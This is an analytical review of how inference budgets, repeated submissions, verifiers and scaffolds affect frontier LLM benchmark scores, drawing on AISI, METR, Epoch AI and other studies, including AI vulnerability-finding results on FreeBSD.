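McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this on seven benchmarks. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same plain ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations). For the other two, they reused AISI's results on 71 short cybersecurity exercises and The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.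 The combined data cover 12 models.

The set-up was simple on purpose:

- *Large budgets.* Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the short cyber exercises and 100 million on The Last Ones.
- *Compaction.* This started when the context passed 130,000 tokens.
- *Repeated submission.* The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

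On the main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times with a correctness signal and five times without one. The signal was whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. Without the signal, the scaffold replied only that it had saved the answer. The cyber tests always included the signal.

In both conditions, an attempt earned credit for its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. Reaching even the scores without a signal in practice would therefore require someone to pick out the right answer at the end. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. In a small pilot, having a model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

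### How far scores rise

The table shows the average gain in points from the top of the usual range of published budgets to the largest budget tested. The increases in budget range from 1.4 times to 625 times, so the last two columns convert each gain to a common rate:

$$\text{points per tenfold increase} = \frac{\text{gain}}{\log_{10}(\text{tested budget}/\text{usual budget})}$$

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budgets | Gain, no signal | Gain, with signal | Per tenfold, no signal | Per tenfold, with signal |
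|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M, 10M | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5M | 8.3 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10M | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the small gain on Terminal-Bench mostly reflects a small increase in budget. The budget rose by only 37%, and the score was climbing almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as on FrontierMath. This rate is rough because Terminal-Bench normally limits time instead of tokens, and the 7.3 million tokens is a conversion.

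The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems per model. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the same research differently. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but does not specify whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. The models averaged about 66% on Terminal-Bench and 67% on SWE-Bench Pro at the full budgets, so a relative gain of 25% would be a rise of about 13 points from around 53%, while a 25-point gain would start from around 41%. Both curves rise slowly near the top, which makes the relative reading more plausible, but they could be much steeper at low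 budgets. Either way, the gain is far larger than the one in the table because it starts from a smaller budget.

### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having reached its plateau if it rises at less than 1 point per tenfold increase over the last doubling of the budget. That works out at 0.3 points for the doubling. By this test:

- *Terminal-Bench and the short cyber exercises* had no plateau within the tested range. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on the first, and all ten at 50 million on the second.
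- *The Last Ones* was still rising for three of five models at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.
- *FrontierMath* levelled off earlier for the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, while later models generally kept improving. The split was weaker without the correctness signal.
- *Humanity's Last Exam* never levelled off within the usual 64,000 tokens. Without the signal, five of the six models did so before 5 million. With it, four did.
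- *SWE-Bench Pro* gave no clear pattern.
- *HealthBench* levelled off for every model within the usual 16,000 tokens.

On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 attempts per condition, so just two late successes are enough to meet the cut-off for a curve that is still rising. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 met the cut-off in both conditions, Opus 4.5 only without the signal, and Opus 4.6 only with it, which looks a lot like chance.

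Many of the plateaus may also come from the set-up. Without the correctness signal, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and fewer than 8% used up their tokens. A higher token limit wouldn't have helped the attempts that ended early, so these curves show where the model ran out of new answers in this scaffold. A handoff to a fresh agent, like the one that helped in Fulcrum's tests, might produce new answers. On Terminal-Bench, where 34% of attempts without the signal used up their tokens, more tokens alone could help.

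In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR points out that the score at a plateau isn't well defined if performance never stops rising, a problem related to Noam Brown's criticism of scores at a fixed budget. METR also distinguishes between following one long run and making separate runs with different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues followed long runs, taking the score at 1 million tokens from attempts that could use 10 million or more. An agent told it had only 1 million tokens might work faster or submit sooner. If so, the curves overstate what the extra tokens add, though METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

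### What a correctness signal adds

Most published tests accept one answer per attempt. Letting the model submit more answers improved results on all five main benchmarks. This table shows how many points results rose from the first answer to the best result after any number of answers. HealthBench awards partial credit, so an answer there passes if it scores above the median.

| Benchmark | No signal | With signal |
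|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

These gains overlap with the gains from larger budgets, so the gains in the two tables shouldn't be added. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 13 to 16 points, but nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3, because the useful second and third answers came well within the usual budget. A published score from a single submission can therefore be too low even if the token limit was generous.

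The signal made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, the signal let the model keep guessing until it was right, and reaching 90% of the gain took about 13 answers. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by trying each option. Someone with an open question in chemistry or history has nobody to tell the model which answers are wrong, so the 9-point figure is closer to what that person could expect, and even that assumes they would recognise the right answer in the list.

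The signal is more realistic for a programmer with a test suite. But in SWE-Bench Pro it comes from the tests that decide the final score, and a real project's existing tests may miss mistakes that those tests catch.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models scored higher at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the higher scores mainly to newer models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Token savings were less consistent, with clear reductions on four of six benchmarks.

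AISI goes further and says that newer models gain disproportionately from extra tokens. The evidence is strong for the short cyber exercises, where the rank correlation between release date and how steeply performance rose with tokens was 0.94 across ten models. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, which could be chance with only six models each. It was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

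Long tasks provide a more general reason for budgets to matter. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one, and compared that with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

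As an illustration, AISI says an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. Those round figures rise much faster than the fitted curve. If an hour's work takes 1 million tokens, the exponents above imply 13 to 40 million for a 40-hour week. The curve is the better guide within the range of the data, though the data varied widely around it.

### Turning a larger budget into months of progress

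The clearest measured effect of budget on time horizon comes from AISI's short cyber exercises. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best current models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. These horizons are for 80% reliability, a stricter standard than the usual 50%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Twenty times the tokens would then be equivalent to

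$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{14}{2}\right) \approx 2.8 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2.8 \times 4.7 \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

of progress. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in budget, which gives 2.6 doublings, or 12 months.

The 4.7-month figure comes from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. The calculation therefore estimates how long someone who kept to that small budget would have to wait for a model with a 14-hour horizon. One could just as reasonably ask how long ago the best models had a 2-hour horizon when given 50 million tokens, and that gives a shorter time. For models released in the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month doubling time shrinks accordingly, it becomes

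$$\frac{4.7}{1.6} \approx 2.9 \text{ months}, \qquad 2.8 \times 2.9 \approx 8 \text{ months}$$

Even this mixes two periods, since the 60% is for models from the past year, while the 4.7-month doubling time is measured from late 2024. The doubling time is also uncertain. Leaving out any one model moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which changes the original 13 months to between 11.5 and 14. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling time of 8 months, which would have given 22 months instead of 13. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the 4.7-month trend by a wide margin.

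The 14-hour estimate is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is longer than any task AISI can test, since the longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours. Only six exercises take 8 hours or more, and AISI has few timed human attempts at those. Even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI wrote that without the limit, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". It later produced the 14-hour estimate by adding statistical constraints when fitting the curve, so the number depends partly on how AISI did the fitting.

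The conversion also can't be applied to other work. METR tried a fourfold budget increase with Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on software tasks, and the time horizon barely changed. At the rate in AISI's cyber data, the increase would have added about 1.3 doublings, or six months. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

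### Cost, and one long attempt or many short ones

In that study, AISI and the security company Irregular found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. MIRI objects that inference scaling has diminishing returns and eventually reaches a plateau. Returns do diminish, even where no plateau is in sight, because each further gain of the same size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

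FrontierMath shows how quickly this adds up. Averaged over both conditions, ten times the budget raised the score from about 51% to 62.5%. If every attempt used its full budget, the average cost would rise from about 2 million tokens per success to 16 million. But each *additional* success would cost

$$\frac{10 - 1}{0.625 - 0.508} \approx 77 \text{ million tokens}$$

The true cost is lower because some attempts stop early. The extra successes may still not be worth the price to a company with thousands of similar jobs, but they may be to someone who badly needs one particular answer. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Measuring the effect costs more than a single run because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

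AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) at several budgets. On hard tasks, this cost first fell as the budget grew, because very short runs rarely succeeded. It later rose as more money went into runs that had already gone wrong. Once a run reaches the budget where the cost per success is lowest, starting again is cheaper than continuing, provided that a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding and there is a way to detect success.

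McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten included a right answer. The averages below are for each benchmark's largest budget and combine attempts with and without the correctness signal.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts, same total budget | Total budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
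| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

If a task takes 2 million tokens, ten attempts limited to 1 million tokens each will all fail. But if a model answers an exam question correctly 20% of the time using 50,000 tokens, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer 89% of the time. At ordinary budgets, most software tasks are like the first example and most exam questions are like the second.

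The comparisons behind the two large gains probably didn't hold token use equal. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, almost all the attempts without the signal stopped when the model repeated itself, so a single attempt usually left most of its budget unused. Ten fresh starts probably used more tokens as well as covering more approaches.

Newer models gained less from starting again, apparently because they are better at recovering from their own mistakes during a run. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

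Choosing among many answers is also harder than producing them. METR cites work from 2024 in which coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. In areas with no automatic check, though, majority voting and trained scoring models stopped helping after several hundred samples. The quality of the verifier, rather than the budget, may therefore limit what many short attempts can achieve in those areas.

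### Budgets of a billion tokens or more

Some evaluations already use much larger budgets than these. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt on 20 long technical tasks, compared with the 10 million that AISI allowed on Terminal-Bench.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, allows the largest inference budgets in this section. Most attempts in the original study could use 1 billion tokens, and the public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against visible tests. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones. The scaffold is again a simple ReAct loop with compaction.

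In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they strictly failed the task. Many other software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. If the $251 was spent evenly over the run, a $10 cap would have stopped the agent after about 33 minutes.

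One attempt at a larger program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives overall solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

These results show that an agent in a simple scaffold can make good use of a very large budget, at least on this kind of work. They don't show how much of each score came from the last tenfold increase in budget. Showing that would require a curve like AISI's for the same models. The tasks also suit long runs unusually well, because they are specified more completely than most real projects. The agent can use the original program to check what any output should be, and the visible tests to see how close it is.

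Memorisation may also have helped, because the original programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but can't rule out some effect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* quotes a reply from METR, which said that the tasks were less representative than hoped and that models had partly saturated the benchmark while METR and Epoch AI were still building it.

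*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark from a month earlier, had a very different outcome. It asked nine models to rebuild programs, giving them each program and its documentation. None fully solved any of the 200 tasks, and the best model passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of them. The difference can't all be credited to MirrorCode's budget, because the ProgramBench tasks include some very large programs, such as the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite, and the agents did not receive the example tests that MirrorCode provided.

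A large budget also doesn't make up for an older model. Clark quotes the MirrorCode researchers as saying the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Newer models aren't always cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

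## When scaffolds fail to rescue weak models

Arithmetic partly explains why an older model with a very large budget still loses to a newer one. A scaffold can repeat a task, check the answers or split the work into steps. But repetition only helps if the model sometimes succeeds, checking only helps if the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, and even small error rates compound over a long chain of steps. The acting model's weights are fixed in every result below.

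### More attempts at the same task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, five attempts include at least one success 97% of the time when $p = 0.5$. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 149 attempts when $p = 0.02$ and is impossible when $p = 0$.

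In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem. In their best-known result, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite on one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs, compared with 26.7% for one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold, and cost about a fifth as much.

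The weakest models did much worse than the formula suggests. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage would have reached 86% if every problem had $p = 0.0002$, but $p$ was tiny for a few problems and practically zero for the rest. Eight Pythia models solved nothing in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contained less code.

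High coverage doesn't always indicate much skill, either. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 tries per problem. But the test checks only the final answer, a short number, so some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses.

Putting an average $p$ into the formula always overstates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model may not help much. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, so the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

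Newer models have the same problem. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano solves 67% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. Given eight attempts per task, it solved 79% at least once. It would have solved practically all of them if the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent.

### Picking the right answer with an imperfect test

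Coverage assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, and the scaffold keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Each attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability $p$ and an accepted wrong answer with probability $f(1-p)$. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is therefore

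$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Written as odds, this is $\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1}{f}$. The verifier multiplies the model's odds of success by $1/f$, and drawing more samples does not raise them further.

| | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, $p = 0.5$ | 95% | 83% |
| Weak model, $p = 0.02$ | 29% | 9% |

A strong model with a good verifier gives a correct final answer 95% of the time, compared with 9% for a weak model with a poor verifier. In 100 attempts, the weak model produces at least one correct answer 87% of the time, but the verifier has nearly always accepted a wrong answer first. To match a single unchecked attempt by the strong model, the weak model would need a verifier that accepts only about 2% of wrong answers.

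*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, tested whether weaker models could match stronger ones on short Python problems by sampling solutions until one passed a verifier. The verifier was each benchmark's original unit tests, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether the solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy even with infinite sampling.

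*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that the formula predicts this pattern even if $f$ is the same for every model. Iyengar finds that $f$ rises with a model's ability, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes more closely resemble correct answers. This helps the weak model, but not enough to reverse the pattern.

Wrong answers can also do harm. If a correct answer has a value of 1 and an accepted wrong one has a value of $-c$, submitting an accepted answer has positive expected value only when its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$. If a bug does four times as much harm as a working program does good, that threshold is 80%, which the weak model can't reach with either verifier in the table. At this ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. The models had already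 solved the easy problems in early attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard ones and were riskier.

These experiments used 2024 models and human-written tests that rejected no correct solutions. A subset of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect. Stroebl and colleagues expect model-written tests to make things worse, but did not try them.

The newer work by Sunkaraneni and colleagues is more favourable to small models. After GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts, their selector rejected suspicious candidates, compared the rest in pairs and chose one without seeing the hidden tests. This raised the score from 67% to 76.4%, which is 78% of the way to the 79% coverage limit. Repeating comparisons that are only slightly better than chance can still give a reliable choice, provided that their errors are independent.

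Selectors often fail to pick a correct attempt even when the model has produced one. With a fixed set of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, a selector recovered only 24% of the possible gain, and 40% when it could see more of the surrounding code. Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from majority voting or a trained scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

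One remedy is to combine several weak judges, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) proposes, but the paper warns that a plain average lets the worst judges drag down the result. Mistakes that judges share are harder to average away. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If eight independent judges each accepted half of all wrong answers, six or more would accept the same wrong answer only 14% of the time. Extra judge calls lower precision when majority voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics test but not on a set of science questions.

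### Errors that add up over many steps

If a task needs $n$ steps in a row and each succeeds independently with probability $r$, the whole task succeeds with probability $r^n$:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%, \qquad 0.9^{100} \approx 0.003\%$$

A scaffold that catches and corrects half of all errors raises the 99% model's success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, but it raises the 90% model's only from almost nothing to 0.6%. To bring the weaker model up to 37%, the scaffold would have to correct nine errors in ten. The same scaffold can therefore help one model a great deal and another very little. This may partly explain why newer models gained more from extra tokens in some of AISI's tests, though Starace did not find that a model's strength reliably predicts how much its scaffold matters.

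The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that edits the wrong line can see the test fail and try again, so it may finish long tasks despite making many mistakes. But a false assumption made early can stay in the context and spoil every later step.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require steps to be independent. If the chance of failure at each step, given everything that has happened so far, is at most $\varepsilon$, then an $n$-step task fails with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a 100-step task fails at most 10% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the bound for the same task is 100%, which is uninformative.

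### A million steps by a small model

The strongest counterexample comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier research had found that leading models mostly failed beyond five or six disks. With a scaffold, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, solved the puzzle with twenty disks, making all $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves correctly.

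The scaffold used a separate model call for every move and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer, a required lead of $k$ votes raises the success rate of a step from $r$ to

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^{k}}$$

The model's error rate on a single move was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about 1 in a billion and raises the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake from practically zero to 99.9%.

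According to the formula, a 95% chance of finishing requires a lead of eight votes when accuracy per step is 90%, and a lead of 42 when it is 60%. If accuracy is below 50% and the errors are all the same wrong answer, voting lowers accuracy further, because that answer usually wins.

GPT-4.1 mini was therefore not weak at the task the scaffold gave it. Although it was bad at solving the whole puzzle, it was excellent at single moves, which were all that Meyerson and colleagues had it make. They also put a winning strategy, the current position and the previous move into every prompt. They supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. This helped the model less than it might seem, since models usually suggest the same strategy when asked. But someone still had to decide what counted as a step and what information each call needed, and a short computer program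 can solve the puzzle anyway.

The scaffold also worked partly because the model, by luck, rarely repeated an error on the same step. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers helped keep repeated errors rare. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. In a less uniform task, a single step that the model consistently gets wrong would ruin the result, however many votes the scaffold collected.

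The experiment is good evidence that a scaffold can make a cheap model extremely reliable at something it already does well. It doesn't show whether a scaffold can also find the right steps. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where model calls also split the problem into steps.

### Weak and strong models in the same scaffold

METR's 2024 experiment tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the same four scaffolds. The extra tools and sampling in the fullest scaffold did not bring GPT-3.5 Turbo up to GPT-4's score in the simplest one. GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed GPT-4 by about 25 points in the fullest scaffold, which puts it at roughly 13%, while GPT-4 scored 30% in the simplest scaffold.

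The reward model in the fullest scaffold may be part of the reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo's agent used a reward model based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its verifier was weaker too. METR's tasks also gave the agent no feedback on its submissions. LATS, the scaffold that helped GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 at writing short programs, depends on such feedback.

METR warns that it tuned its scaffolds mostly for GPT-4 and largely reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Equal effort on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have narrowed the gap between the models. The choice of tasks probably widened it, since METR included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on at least one task in the group.

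Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a more recent and much larger project, an Anthropic experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run). Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

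Carlini had tried the same project with each model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. These are one researcher's summaries, without scores, and Carlini doesn't say whether the older models had the same budget or scaffold. The results are still consistent with how errors compound over long tasks, where a modest improvement in reliability can make the difference between a compiler that passes tests and one that builds Linux.

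The loop that kept the agents running was a few lines long. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because he thought Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the verifier was "nearly perfect". When all 16 agents got stuck on the same Linux bug and kept overwriting one another's fixes, he changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, built most of the system and Claude's compiler built only a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had built, so each agent could work on a different bug.

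Even with this much help, Opus 4.6 could not write a small enough version of the part of the compiler that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors, so that part still relies on GCC. Carlini tried hard to remove several other limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked.

### Small models with the search done for them

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major software. Days later, Fort claimed in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small open models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system for finding such flaws. He gave eight models the isolated function containing Mythos's best-known discovery, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system, and told them where the function's input came from.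 All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time, found the bug.

A reader then pointed out that one of these models also reported a bug after the function had been fixed. Fort repeated the test with six models on both the original and corrected code. Every model found the real bug every time, but so would a model that always answers "vulnerable", and the six models also reported a bug in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code.

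The formula for imperfect verifiers shows why this matters, with $p$ now standing for the share of files that contain a serious flaw. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, and a model finds every flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound files, only about 2% of its reports are correct. In a system the size of the FreeBSD kernel, with roughly 35,000 files, the model would raise about 1,750 false alarms.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, measured how much isolating the function had helped the models. Semgrep ran each model eight times on the whole FreeBSD file and eight times on the function alone, using a plain prompt. The table counts the runs in which a model gave the right function as its main finding and explained part of the mechanism. It leaves out DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep gives conflicting counts for it.

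| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Selecting the code made far more difference than choosing between Opus and Qwen. When given the whole file, Opus usually mentioned the right function, but only after reporting a different bug. The small models in Fort's test had matched Mythos on the work that remained after someone had found the relevant code.

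In *System Over Model*, Fort took up the challenge by building nano-analyzer, a scaffold that searches for bugs itself. For every file in a project, one model call writes a briefing, another looks for bugs, and several more try to reject each finding. Fort used it to test weak and strong models on the whole FreeBSD file. The table shows in how many of three runs each model reported the bug, so the ideal is 3 before the fix and 0 after it.

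| Model | Function alone, before fix | Function alone, after fix | nano-analyzer, before fix | nano-analyzer, after fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | – | – | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3 | 0 |

The scaffold seems to have rescued GPT-OSS-20B. It stopped the false reports, and the model still found the bug twice in a file of 1,653 lines. Three runs are too few to rank the models, since even three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate of about 30%. On a harder flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, GPT-5.4 succeeded three times and its nano version once. Fort adds that nano-analyzer would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found with its full system.

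Fort then ran GPT-5.4 nano over the entire FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the scaffold's own checks, and Fort used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were genuine and previously unreported, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a 26-year-old memory error that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. The weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total model fees.

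The scan is better evidence for weak models than the single-function test, because nobody told the model where to look. But the scan depended on work that the small model did not do. Fort had written prompts about common memory errors, some of the 1,700 lines of code were there only to interpret the model's badly formatted output, and people and other AI tools separated the real bugs from the false ones. Nobody ran a stronger model over the same kernel in the same scaffold, so the scan can't show how much a weak model misses.

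A later comparison, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, reports that an open-weight model costing $4.29 per run beat Mythos at finding flaws that let one user reach another's data. The open-weight model was more accurate and found more of the known flaws, but the conditions were not equal. Mythos ran in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep graded Mythos's answers by a different method.

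Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's clearest advantage is in turning them into working attacks, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. Mythos also raised fewer false alarms, partly because building an attack tests whether a flaw is real. A scaffold built around a weaker model needs some other way to check flaws as reliably.

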